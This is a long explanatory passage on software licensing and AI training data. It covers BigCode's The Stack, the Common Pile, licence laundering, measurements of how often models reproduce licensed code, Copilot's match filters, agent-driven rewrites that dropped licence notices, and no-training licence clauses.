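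The model trained on permissively licensed code still matched similarly sized versions of OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen, which solved 36.3% and 35.2% of the HumanEval problems. The gap between permissive and unfiltered code probably reflects the quantity of code more than its quality, since the unfiltered Python files took up almost four times as much space. These models were tiny even for 2022, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones.

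StarCoder, a model with 15.5 billion weights, was a more realistic trial. BigCode trained it on a trillion tokens from the permissive files and related material such as GitHub discussions. Li and colleagues report that it matched or outperformed code-cushman-001, the OpenAI model that GitHub first used in the commercial version of Copilot. A developer could therefore build a tool comparable to early Copilot without using any code that BigCode's filter recognised as copyleft.

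### Files without a licence in the second version

BigCode took the code for The Stack v2 from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit that preserves source code. The resulting training set was about four times as large as StarCoder's. This time the GitHub log gave no licence for 97% of the repositories. In those, the team ran a program called ScanCode on files likely to mention a licence, such as LICENSE or README, then applied each licence it found to the files under the same path. A repository no longer had to have a single licence, so this method can handle a project that keeps someone else's library in a subfolder with its own licence.

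More importantly, BigCode now kept files for which it had found no licence. Lozhkov and colleagues call these files "unlicensed", a term that is unrelated to the Unlicense. For these files, a developer who trains on the whole second version depends on fair use, the European exception or a similar rule.

BigCode continued to leave out copyleft code, citing the fairly small amount of it and uncertainty about what the programmers who wrote it wanted. This is a reasonable way to respect programmers' wishes, but leaving out copyleft code while keeping code without a licence is a backwards way to comply with licences, because the GPL permits private copying and a repository without a licence does not.

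BigCode published the archive's identifiers for the source files used in training. The list contains none of the code, so publishing it should not require a licence from the authors, but anyone who uses it to download the files makes new copies. BigCode also used software to remove personal details such as names and email addresses from the training files. If the software removed names from copyright headers, those files lost part of their copyright notices.

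*The Stack* still has a reputation as a permissive data set, and its second version remains widely used. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of coding models, calls it "the current industry standard". A developer who wants only permissive code has to check each file's licence field and discard files without one.

### Searching for the source of generated code

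BigCode recorded where its files came from and used the records to build a search tool for people who write code with StarCoder. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), the tool is meant to let users check the origin of output and "respect any licensing conditions".

To trace code that StarCoder suggests, the search tool first checks whether 50-character pieces of it appear in the training data. It uses a Bloom filter, a compact index that can test for a string without storing the text. The filter takes up 26 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the data, so the check is quick. If the tool finds a match, the user can search a full index of the training files, which leads to the original file and repository and records the username and licence.

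If the developer has kept the training files, the search can often trace a suggestion to its source, which the model still cannot do. The user can then copy the right notice into the product.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the tool's limits. The quick check can return false matches, and it misses passages that are too short. It also looks for exact strings, so it may miss a copied function whose variables have been renamed. Neither step separates protected code from routine lines that thousands of programmers have written. If the training data lists the wrong licence for a file, the tool will show the user that licence.

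### The Common Pile

Three years after the first version of The Stack, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tried to extend filtering by licence to text of every kind in *The Common Pile v0.1*. Following the Open Knowledge Foundation's definition, they call a text openly licensed if its owner has explicitly allowed everyone to access, use, modify and share it for any purpose. They also accept works in the public domain. Licences that forbid commercial use or modified versions do not qualify.

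For software, the Common Pile accepts the licences on the Blue Oak Council's list. For text, it accepts Creative Commons licences that require attribution, including CC BY-SA, which also requires adapted works to carry the same licence. It therefore contains text under a condition much like copyleft, although its code filter excludes the GPL.

Kandpal and colleagues concede that an author who chose an open licence may never have thought about training. They answer that most such licences contain wording that covers "all media and formats whether now known or hereafter devised". That phrase comes from Creative Commons, and the MIT, BSD, ISC and Apache licences contain nothing like it. For most code, the argument therefore has to rest on how broadly the licence grants permission in general.

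The collection comes to about 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources. Code makes up more than 60% of it, followed by government and legal documents, wikis and research papers. The rest includes old books, discussion forums, textbooks and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

Almost all the code in the Common Pile comes from The Stack v2. The team used BigCode's licence detection and kept only openly licensed files, dropping those without a licence. They added comments and discussions from GitHub projects under Blue Oak licences, because GitHub's terms also apply a repository's licence to those contributions. For training, they narrowed the code to 15 languages, including documentation formats, and favoured files that were well documented and useful for teaching.

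They also warn that the licence on a collection may not cover the works in it. Several large sets of web text carry the ODC-By licence, which covers the database as a whole and leaves each page under its author's copyright. The licence gives users permission to copy the compilation, but not necessarily anything in it.

Kandpal and colleagues consider attribution fairly easy for republished data and much harder for a model's output. Attributing data still takes some care, because they also released a version cleaned for training, from which they had deleted repeated passages such as page numbers and licence statements.

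### What the Comma models could do

To test whether such data is good enough, the team trained two models called Comma, each with seven billion weights, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They compared each with older models of the same size, trained with a similar amount of compute, whose developers had not restricted themselves to openly licensed data.

The first Comma model beat its rivals, including Meta's original Llama, on more than half of the tests. It did well on factual knowledge and especially programming, but worse on some tests of everyday common sense. The authors suspect that the Common Pile has too few personal blogs, hobby pages and similar writing. The second model was competitive with Llama 2 and two others, even though the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens.

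These competing models dated from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size that Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, outperformed Comma on most tests. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that openly licensed data can produce about as good a model as unfiltered data when both models get the same modest amount of training. It does not show whether anyone could find enough openly licensed data to train a leading model.

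Much of Comma's training data is still under copyright, so it isn't a public-domain model. The team came closer to one in a smaller experiment, when they trained a model on KL3M, an existing data set made up almost entirely of government documents. It did worse in all seven tests than a model trained on the team's own data with the same design and amount of training. Avoiding licensed works frees a developer from every duty to include notices, but it seems to result in a worse model.

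### How one copied file gets the wrong licence

Kandpal and colleagues use the term "licence laundering" for republishing a work under an incorrect licence. The person who does this typically doesn't own the work, and often doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

A programmer might write a file that checks barcodes and publish it on GitHub under the GPL. A second programmer who needs a barcode checker for a web shop might copy the file unchanged and put the shop's code on GitHub under the MIT licence. GitHub would then host two copies of the file under different licences, although only the first programmer had the right to choose the file's licence.

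The Stack's first version accepted a file if at least one repository that contained it was permissive. BigCode sensibly chose this rule to keep MIT-licensed files in the data set, since GPL projects often include them. But the rule also admits GPL files that have been copied into permissive repositories, as Kocetkov and colleagues warned could happen. The barcode file enters The Stack this way, through the web shop.

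The file's author may try to withdraw it, but BigCode removes only the repositories under the author's own account, so the copy in the web shop stays. If StarCoder later reproduces the barcode checker, the search tool may lead the user to the shop's copy. The user then adds the shop owner's MIT notice to the product and believes this meets the licence terms, although the GPL's conditions apply and the real author gets no credit.

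The second version does not solve the problem, because BigCode's program finds the MIT licence in the shop's main folder and applies it to the barcode file. The Common Pile then copies that label. Kandpal and colleagues did guard against laundering elsewhere. They rejected several data sets with unreliable licence information, and they chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand to make sure that the uploaders had made the videos. They could hardly do the same for millions of repositories, and they admit that the Common Pile probably contains some laundered material.

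The false label matters most when someone publishes the data set, because the publisher must follow the GPL for a file it believes is under MIT.

### Copyleft code in permissive data sets

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements*, measured how common such overlaps are. For each programming language, they downloaded up to 10,000 repositories licensed under the GPL or the AGPL, a related licence that also covers software offered over a network. They looked for exact copies of the repositories' files in six public data sets by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Two of the six, RedPajama and the first version of The Stack, were supposed to contain only permissively licensed code.

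Separately, they searched the comment at the top of each file for the names of the same copyleft licences:

| Data set | Permissive code only? | Exact copies of files in copyleft repositories | Files with a copyleft licence in the first comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | Yes | 6.14% | 0.78% |
| RedPajama | Yes | 5.49% | 0.05% |
| The Pile | No | 22.80% | 4.56% |
| CodeParrot | No | 14.34% | 15.21% |
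| GitHub-Code | No | 4.81% | 6.56% |
| CodeClippy | No | 11.24% | 3.97% |

The 6.14% for The Stack amounts to 16 million files, but these aren't necessarily violations. Katzy and colleagues note that an identical file may have started in an MIT project and legally moved to a GPL one. BigCode wanted to keep such files. On the other hand, their method misses any copy that differs by even a single space, and they sampled only some of the copyleft repositories on GitHub.

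The comments at the top of the files are better evidence. About two million files in The Stack named a copyleft licence there, and a detection program that read these comments could have flagged them. This figure may include some files that can also be used under a permissive licence, since some projects let users choose between MIT and the GPL. The two filtered sets had far smaller shares of these files than the other four, which suggests that sorting by repository removes most, but not all, of the openly labelled copyleft code.

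The same study found "distribution disclaimers", which it describes as discouraging copying, in 6.5% of the opening comments in The Stack. This result needs more caution because one of the phrases the team searched for, "following conditions are met", is part of the standard BSD licence. Some of the supposed warnings are therefore ordinary permissive notices. Others are real, such as a header that calls the code confidential and forbids reproduction.

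Katzy and colleagues concluded that no language model up to then had been trained on data entirely free of licensing problems. Their evidence did not establish this, because many developers had never released their data and duplicated code does not by itself prove a licensing problem. Their advice is easier to accept. They recommend that developers search a data set for such problems before training, because removing information from a model's weights afterwards is unreliable.

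### Missing licence texts and notices

Even a correct label may be of limited use if the licence text and the owner's name are missing. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked for both in data sets and models on Hugging Face and in applications on GitHub. They linked each data set to models listed as trained on it, and each model to applications that loaded it, which produced 124,278 chains covering 3,338 data sets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

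In 28,724 of these chains, the data set, the model and the application were all labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD 3-clause. The team used ScanCode to look for a licence text at least 90% complete and for a copyright notice:

| Type | Number checked | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

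Large organisations did no better. Only seven of 462 models and data sets from 15 prominent publishers had both. The design of the two websites probably explains this. GitHub users are used to adding a licence file, while Hugging Face users usually enter the licence as a line of metadata at the top of a description page.

Jewitt and colleagues call this "permissive washing" and argue that without the text, reuse may fall outside the licence, leaving the user without permission. That is probably too pessimistic when the owner chose the label. Someone who publishes a data set as "MIT" has referred to a well-known public text, and a court would most likely accept this as permission. A user also can't be blamed for failing to reproduce a copyright line that the owner never wrote. The missing name matters more when the label is doubtful, because users then have nobody to ask whether the publisher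 owned the work.

The team also took the few data sets and models that had both a licence text and a copyright notice, and checked whether that notice appeared in whatever was built on them. It appeared in 16 of 58 models trained on such data sets (28%) and in 121 of 2,104 links from models to applications (6%).

These figures don't measure how often people break licences. A model's publisher owes the notice for a data set only if the weights contain copies of it, which courts still dispute. Many of the applications probably contain no copy of the model. The team identified them by finding code that loads a model by name, and such code often downloads the weights from Hugging Face when the program runs. A programmer who publishes only that code has not distributed the model, so owes no notice for it. Publishing an application that includes the weights does distribute the model, but the study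 does not separate the two kinds of application.

The chains also come from an unusually well-documented part of the field. Only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 had their training data sets listed. For the rest, an outsider who wanted to comply with the training data's licences would not know which ones to read.

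## Tests of whether models reproduce licensed code

The MIT, BSD and Apache licences most clearly require notice when a model outputs a substantial part of someone's program, whatever courts decide about text memorised in a model's weights. How often this duty arises therefore depends on how often models reproduce code. Published rates range from about one suggestion in 11,000 to nearly a third of generated files, mostly because researchers used different prompts and defined a match differently.

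### Measurements from 2026

A model can write code that resembles a training file without having memorised it, because many programmers would write the same thing. To distinguish this from memorisation, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues compared each model with an earlier version that had not yet been through the same round of training (*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, 2026). They gave both versions a function's opening line and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and had them write the rest of the function. The functions were 10 to 50 lines long and contained distinctive logic, such as hard-coded business rules.

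OLMo-3-32B, an open model, reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions nearly word for word, compared with 1.2% for its earlier version. For 0.5% of the functions, only the later version did so. Across the models and languages in the study, this share ranged from 0.3% to 1.0%. It may understate memorisation, because some earlier versions had already been trained on part of the code, or overstate it, because extra training also makes a model better at programming in general.

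The team also ran the generated code. In 0.3% to 3.4% of cases, only the later version produced a function that behaved like the original but looked different. This is a concern for companies with secret algorithms, but it matters less for copyright, which doesn't protect what a program does. However, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) points out that similarity beyond the literal text can still support an infringement claim.

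Coding agents build whole programs, so tests based on completing single functions may not reflect how they behave. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to rebuild published protein-design tools from a paper or its abstract, without internet access. They measured how much of the agents' code matched the original in runs of at least 25 tokens.

For ProteinMPNN, a 2022 tool under the MIT licence, Claude Opus 5 averaged 6.3% overlap with only the abstract and 1.6% with the full paper. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at or below 0.2%. For RFdiffusion3, released in September 2025, no agent exceeded 0.3%. Muthupandiyan and colleagues note that ProteinMPNN is older and more widely copied. Each average comes from three attempts, and 25 tokens is only a few lines, so some of the overlap may be standard code.

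### LiCoEval's threshold

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) built *LiCoEval*, a benchmark that tests whether a model can name the licence of the code it reproduces, which neither earlier study did. They first worked out when similarity is good evidence of copying. Courts can infer copying from "striking similarity", which means two works are too alike for anyone to have produced the second independently.

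The team used WizardCoder, a model whose training data is public. They asked it to complete 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 that it had almost certainly never seen. Text similarity alone did not separate the two groups, because the model sometimes reproduced an unseen function exactly. The team therefore required all of the following:

- The original function body has more than 10 lines.
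- Its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through the code, is above 3.
- The generated code scores above 0.6 on at least one of three measures of text similarity.
- At least one comment is identical.

Only 24 outputs met this standard, and all were copies of functions from the training data. A second round with new functions and a second model produced 33 more, again all from the training data. Five experienced developers and three software lawyers reviewed those 33 pairs, and on average they ruled out independent creation in 32. They did not review pairs below the threshold. The threshold excludes any copy that drops every comment, even one of 200 lines, and Xu and colleagues accept that it may miss many real copies.

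### What LiCoEval found

The benchmark contains 4,187 functions from widely reused Python files that state their licence at the top. Half of the functions come from files that appear in at least 54 projects. The team gave each model the code that comes before the function body and asked it to write the body. If the result was strikingly similar to the original, they asked the model for the licence. These are six of the 14 models:

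| Model | Strikingly similar outputs | Permissive licence named correctly | Copyleft licence named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral-22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% of 87 | 0% of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 40% of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0% of 6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0% of 1 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 13 (0.31%) | 23% of 13 | No matches |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 | No matches | No matches |

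All 14 models are now out of date, so the overall pattern matters more than the differences between products. Together they produced 435 strikingly similar outputs, 410 matching permissively licensed code and 25 matching copyleft code. Permissive code made up 73% of the benchmark but 94% of the matches, so a permissive function was about six times as likely to be reproduced as a copyleft one. This is probably partly because some developers filtered their training data by licence. StarCoder2's developers left out the copyleft code they detected, and the model produced no copyleft matches. On these figures, the usual problem is a missing notice, which is fairly easy to fix once the user knows where the code came from.

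The models gave the right licence for about 61% of the permissive matches, but for only two of the 25 copyleft ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies prevent their models from disclosing copyleft sources, though 25 cases are weak evidence.

Even the 61% probably overstates how well the models identify licences. Apache 2.0 covers 84% of the permissive functions in the benchmark, so a model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would have done better than most of those tested. It is also unclear whether the prompts included the comment at the top of the file, which normally states the licence. The written description of the prompts includes it, but a diagram of the method leaves it out. If the models saw that comment, they could have simply copied the licence name from it. Naming the correct licence is also not the same as providing the licence notice.

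### Prompts from known files and ordinary use

LiCoEval takes its prompts from popular files, which makes reproduction much more likely. Its results show what a model can be led to reproduce, but they are weak evidence of how often it does so in daily work.

Surrounding code in the prompt has a similar effect. In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses* (2025), ChatGPT wrote more than 70,000 versions of Java methods from copyleft projects, and was more likely to come close to the original when the prompt included the rest of the class. For 1.48% of the methods, the average similarity to the original was above 0.7, and for 3.35%, at least one version scored above 0.7. In ai-gen-code-search's *Testing for live approximate search of GenAI code*, 30 of 100 generated files matched fragments of open-source code, but the prompts came from existing packages, some of them tiny.

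The best-known measurement of how often a model reproduces its training code in ordinary use is an early one by GitHub (2021). Nearly 300 employees had tried Copilot in their daily work, and an engineer examined 453,780 Python suggestions from 396 "user weeks" (weeks in which one person used Copilot for Python). Software flagged 473 suggestions that shared a sequence of at least 60 words and symbols, about six lines of code, with the training data. The engineer removed near-repeats, repetitive text, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and code that nearly everyone writes the same way. He called the remaining 41 suggestions recitations.

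Copilot recited code 41 times, which is about once per 11,000 suggestions or once per 10 user weeks (95% confidence interval 7 to 13 weeks). Every recited passage appeared in at least 10 files, and 35 appeared in more than 100. Copilot mostly recited at the start of nearly empty files, where it had little context.

GitHub had an obvious interest in a low number, and one employee did most of the sorting, but the company published the data so that others could check it. The age of the data is a bigger problem, because the Copilot of 2021 suggested a few lines at a time, whereas current agents write whole features, and no comparable count for them appears to be public. Checking output against more code might also raise the rate, as researchers from the Software Transparency Foundation and SCANOSS, which makes scanning software, suggested in the SFSCON talk *Does using AI code assistants involve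 OSS plagiarism risk?* (2025).

### An estimate for a team of 20

Suppose 20 programmers each use a coding assistant for 46 weeks a year, which makes 920 user weeks. At GitHub's 2021 rate, they should expect

920 × 41 ÷ 396 ≈ 95 recitations a year.

The confidence interval is about 71 to 131 suggestions. If the programmers keep a third of the 95 suggestions, and half of that code ends up in products the company distributes, about 16 passages a year might need a notice. A team using GitHub's automatic check would have to look through about 1,100 flagged suggestions to find the 95.

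LiCoEval's percentages don't suit this calculation, because its prompts are the openings of famous open-source functions, and hardly any of the team's suggestions would start from one. The team would receive about a million suggestions a year, so applying Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2.01% would wrongly predict 21,000 matches.

The confidence interval covers only chance variation in GitHub's sample. It doesn't account for a different model, a different programming language or agents that write ten times as much code. A team would get a better figure for its own work by scanning a few weeks of its output.

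### Matches that need no notice

Many matches involve no copyright infringement. A sample log in GitHub's documentation shows Copilot matching a solution to FizzBuzz, a beginners' exercise in which a program counts upwards and replaces certain numbers with words. One of the matching files is under version 3 of the GPL. Including FizzBuzz in a product does not mean the product has to be released under the GPL. There are only a few sensible ways to write FizzBuzz, so the merger doctrine probably leaves it unprotected.

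American courts remove unprotected material before they compare two programs. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), the Second Circuit filtered out elements dictated by efficiency or by external constraints, such as the format that another program expects (*A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, 2026). A court may also find the copying too trivial to act on.

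No fixed number of lines makes copying safe. In Oracle v. Google, a jury found that Google had infringed copyright in a nine-line function called rangeCheck, and the Federal Circuit upheld that finding in 2014. Copyright may protect a short function with an unusual table of values, but very little of a 60-line block that sets up a standard network connection.

LiCoEval's threshold excludes most trivial code, but a match above it can still point to the wrong author. Xu and colleagues give an example in which WizardCoder reproduces a function that logs in to Google Sheets, with six identical comments. Those comments come from Google's own published sample code, so the programmer whose repository matched had evidently copied them too, and a notice in that programmer's name would credit the wrong person.

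### Filters that block or cite matches

According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), Copilot gained a setting in June 2022 that blocks suggestions of 150 characters or more that match public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. A year later, GitHub (2023) let users choose to see such suggestions with the repositories that contain the same code. When a user accepts a matching suggestion, Copilot now logs the address of each matching file and any licence it finds. Copilot's cloud agent records matches in its session logs.

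With the blocking setting, the user doesn't have to include a notice, but the author gets no credit. The citing setting shows the user whose code it is, much as StarCoder's search tool does, so the user can add the notice.

GitHub reports that typically less than 1% of Copilot's suggestions match code in its index. The index covers only public repositories on GitHub, so the search cannot find code that exists only on other sites. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so recent code may be missing. Copilot does not check suggestions that the user has edited, and it probably misses copies with renamed variables. Meeus and colleagues found that a text comparison missed 92% of the functions that behaved like the original.

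In October 2022, the programmer Tim Davis complained that Copilot was "emitting large chunks of my copyrighted code" even with the filter on. His code was under the LGPL, a weak copyleft licence. The output may have come from copies that other people had altered or republished.

Companies have another reason to keep the filter on. Microsoft has promised to pay the legal costs and damages of commercial customers who are sued over Copilot's output, but OpenChain's *AI-Generated Code* (2026) notes that the promise lapses if the customer turns the filters off or deliberately tries to generate infringing material. OpenChain knew of no public case of a company being sued merely for using generated code.

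### Agents with the source code open

Tests of memorisation don't measure copying from a file that an agent has just read. In early 2026, someone used an agent to translate ScanCode, the program that BigCode had used to detect licences, from Python into Rust. According to AboutCode, which maintains ScanCode, the published version lacked the copyright and licence notices of both ScanCode and the outside code it contains. The agent did not need to have memorised ScanCode's code, and a text comparison of the Python and Rust versions would find little overlap. But a translation is a derivative work, and ScanCode's Apache licence requires derivative works to keep those notices.

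Some programmers have agents rewrite code to avoid its licence terms. Dan Blanchard maintains chardet, a library that detects text encodings. In March 2026, he had an agent rewrite it in about five working days and released the result under the MIT licence instead of the LGPL. The library's original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that Blanchard knew the old code too well for the rewrite to be independent.

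A low similarity score would not settle the dispute over chardet. *Launder-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that rewrite whole repositories, warns that low scores "do not establish independent authorship". If chardet's new version copies protected parts of the old one, its MIT label is another case of licence laundering.

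## Licences that forbid training or set terms for it

Some programmers have written their own terms on training instead of waiting for courts to interpret the older licences. On 30 June 2021, the day after GitHub announced Copilot, a developer known as onatm (2021) published one of the first such texts, *License Against the Machine*, which allows every "ORGANIC PERSON" to copy and distribute a program "as long as it is not used for training AI models". Others have added a no-training clause to a well-known permissive licence. Russell Magee, for example, publishes his program xs under the *MIT NON-AI License*.

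### A BSD licence with a no-training clause

SudoVanilla's *1-Clause BSD NON-AI License* begins with the usual BSD permission and requires people to keep the notice with the source code. A second condition is that the source code and any modifications "may not be used for the purpose of training or improving machine learning algorithms". The ban expressly includes data mining, and anyone who puts the code in "an AI-training dataset" breaches the licence.

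The BSD wording suits a ban because it grants permission "provided that" people meet the conditions, so a condition against training puts training outside the permission. SudoVanilla's *MIT NON-AI License* contradicts itself by keeping MIT's phrase "without restriction" and then adding that "the following restrictions apply". A court would probably enforce the specific ban over the general phrase, but a model developer could use the contradiction to dispute the ban.

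The BSD version is also broader than many authors may intend. Suppose the developer of the MIT-licensed address parser releases version 3 under it. A hospital runs the parser to tidy its records before training a model that predicts ambulance delays. The hospital has arguably used the code "for the purpose of training", although the code never enters a training set.

A licence with this clause is not open source. Under the sixth rule of the Open Source Definition, a licence must not restrict anyone from using the program in a specific field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. Training models is also a field of endeavour. The rule applies even if a model developer uses only the source code, because the program includes its source code under the Definition's second rule. The Apathetic License project, which offers a similar add-on for MIT and other licences, warns that the modified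 licence is no longer "official or OSI approved".

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL, has its own definition of free software. A contributor to *Training data access*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, points out that this definition does not mention fields of endeavour, although the FSF interprets it as having the same effect. The GNU Project's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* describes the first freedom as the freedom "to run the program as you wish". Training does not run the program, so the freedoms to study the code and to share modified versions fit better. In LWN's *Is it free software?* (2026), a reader imagines someone who trains a local model on a single project and shares the model's output under that project's licence. A blanket ban on training would forbid this too.

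Losing open-source status limits where code can be used. Linux distributions that accept only free software could not include version 3 of the parser. GPL projects could not include it either, because the GPL does not allow anyone to add restrictions.

### Contextual copyleft

*The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2025) proposes a licence that allows training under certain conditions and extends copyleft from code to the models trained on it. The Drop Times' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility* reports that the licence would treat such a model as a derivative work of the code and require its developer to make the architecture and training data freely available. An academic law journal published the proposal in February 2026.

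Many developers could not meet the condition about data. A company that trained on the parser and ten million other files would have to publish all of them, including files without a licence, which it has no permission to republish. It could comply only by training entirely on data it may publish, such as the Common Pile. For most developers who train on other data, the licence would have much the same effect as a ban on training with the parser.

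Contextual copyleft still has a better claim to be open source than the BSD clause, because it sets terms for training rather than forbidding it. The Definition's ninth rule raises a harder question. It says that a licence must not restrict other software distributed along with the licensed program, and a duty to release other people's files comes close to such a restriction.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) doesn't appear to have reviewed the proposal. In December 2025, contributors to *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a thread on its forum, discussed whether copyleft could cover models that depend on another model's weights or output. One thought such a clause would not automatically violate the Definition, but saw no global consensus. In a related argument in March 2026, the applicant for *AI-MIT License 1.0*, a licence for AI-generated code, told the OSI that a duty to disclose the code's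 AI origin was "an attribution/honesty requirement" and did not restrict use in any field.

Contextual copyleft sets stricter requirements for models than the OSI's late-2024 standard for open-source AI. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, the OSI standard accepts detailed documentation when a developer cannot share the training data. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that forcing models into the open lets people misuse them directly, and they support the licence only alongside regulation of how people use AI.

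### Earlier versions and forks

Neither licence affects code that people already have under MIT or the Unlicense. If the parser's author adopts the no-training clause for version 3, version 2 remains under the MIT licence in every copy and fork. Git normally keeps a project's earlier versions, so a company that clones the new release also gets the last MIT version and its licence file. If version 3 differs from version 2 by 80 lines, the ban covers only those lines.

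The author can combine other contributors' MIT-licensed patches with new code and publish the result under stricter terms, but the patches remain available under the MIT licence.

An author who has released code under the Unlicense may have no copyright left in it, and so may be unable to add new conditions to that code. The author can put a no-training clause on later additions, but anyone else can continue the project from the last Unlicense version and keep it free of conditions.

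Later versions of a licence can also weaken a ban. The Apathetic License add-on applies as "Version 1 or later", and users may choose any later version. The project reserves the right to change or remove restrictions in those versions, so an author who adopts the standard wording depends on the project to keep the ban in place.

### Trainers who need no licence

A no-training clause limits what the owner permits but leaves fair use and other legal exceptions unchanged. As the same reader wrote on LWN, if copyright law cannot restrict training, a ban would need a contract that users accept by clicking, which free-software projects have traditionally avoided. The maker of *NoAiLicense*, an addendum for MIT, Apache and GPL projects, calls it a "good faith effort" and does not guarantee that it works.

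The clause does matter if a developer's fair use defence fails. Under the ordinary MIT licence, the developer could still rely on the licence's grant of rights. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a legal study, argues that the broad grant in most Creative Commons licences covers every stage of training "unless some other license term restricts this grant". The BSD clause is such a term, so the developer would have no permission. In the EU, the clause might also serve as a rights reservation if crawlers can read it.

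Another difficulty with contextual copyleft is that a licence cannot make a model a derivative work by calling it one. The French consultancy inno3 notes that no court has yet decided whether weights trained on copyleft data are a derivative work of that data.

A more robust version of the licence would permit copying for training only if the developer published the model and the data. Even this might fail in California, because the Ninth Circuit held in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights. Training in defiance of a ban involves copying the owner's code, but failing to publish the model and data does not, so the owner might have only a contract claim for that failure.

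Some authors set terms for trained models only as far as copyright law may allow. dskoll (2026), who wrote the calendar program Remind, objects in *Is it free software?* to "copyleft washing", in which someone passes copyleft code through a model and treats the result as free of the licence. But dskoll also wants Remind to remain free software. A draft notice discussed on LWN states that it is unsettled whether a model trained on the code is a derivative work. If it is, and no exception applies, the notice would allow people to distribute the model only under version 2 of the GPL.

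The notice adds no legal duty, since the GPL would have that effect anyway, but it may influence cautious companies. inno3 argues that departing from a licensor's published interpretation is "legally defensible" but has greater drawbacks than taking advantage of a licensor's silence.

No-training clauses probably work best against developers who sort code by licence. The Common Pile should leave out version 3 of the parser if the detection program detects the extra clause and doesn't label the file as ordinary BSD. A company that relies on fair use would have no reason to check, so the clause is likely to keep code from only the most careful developers.

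### The positions of four organisations

None of the four best-known organisations in this field recommends a no-training clause, although their reasons differ.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) does not appear to have taken a position on whether the licences it has approved permit training. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records a discussion of the ModelGo licences, which are for AI models rather than the code they are trained on. A talk by the legal researcher Ramya Chandrasekhar on the OSI's website describes several newer licences for training data. One came from the Allen Institute for AI, which used it for Dolma, a large text collection. It required people to report on new uses of the data and provided for a public list of violators. After objections from the community, the institute switched to a more permissive licence.

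The Free Software Foundation (FSF) opposes restrictions on use but wants models to be free. In slides for a talk in February 2025, it stated that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. In March 2026 it said that Anthropic's training data apparently included a book to which the FSF holds the copyright. It urged developers to give users the complete training inputs, model, settings and source code, and said that in a lawsuit it would ask for "user freedom as compensation". The FSF did not sue, although Slashdot quoted the statement under the headline *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*.

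A month later the FSF condemned Responsible AI Licenses, which forbid harmful uses of AI software such as surveillance. It argued, in a statement quoted in a later Slashdot post, that "we should oppose licenses that restrict how software can be used". The same principle applies to no-training clauses, though the FSF was not discussing them.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects and enforces the GPL, is less certain. In *Open Source AI Definition OSAID Erodes FOSS* (October 2024), its policy fellow Bradley Kühn attacked the OSI's standard for open-source AI. He also wrote that he did not yet know whether respecting users' rights required developers to train only on publicly available data. The Conservancy's *LLM-Backed Generative AI Recommendations Published By SFC* (June 2026) described the licensing obligations for training material as "undecided".

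In those recommendations, the Conservancy advises programmers to "Copyleft Everything". It reasons that every widely used model has apparently trained on copyleft code, so authors who release generated code under other licences "have more to worry about". The advice concerns what people do with a model's output, not how they can keep their own code out of training.

Creative Commons does not recommend most of its licences for software, but its guidance bears on CC0 and on the general problem of using licences to restrict training. Its *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (May 2025) advised that copyright often permits training and that choosing a stricter licence is not an effective way to prevent it. Creative Commons reviewed this advice in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (September 2026) and left it largely unchanged. Its *CC License Guidance* adds that stricter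 terms may limit reuse by people without stopping AI companies, and that only withholding a work guarantees that no AI system will use it.

### What developers want

No large survey appears to have asked programmers who release code under permissive licences whether they meant to allow training. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 31% of AI practitioners, but only 4% of the public, favoured letting companies use copyrighted material without consent. The question covered public data in general. A programmer could oppose training without consent and still regard the MIT licence as consent.

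*What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (2025) surveyed 32 practitioners, including six who had asked to withdraw their code from The Stack. Those six stressed opt-in consent. The researchers acknowledge that asking the owners of millions of repositories for consent would be difficult, and suggest that owners who object add a no-training licence. Because the sample was small and included several people chosen for having already objected, the survey is more useful for understanding the respondents' concerns than for estimating how common those concerns are.

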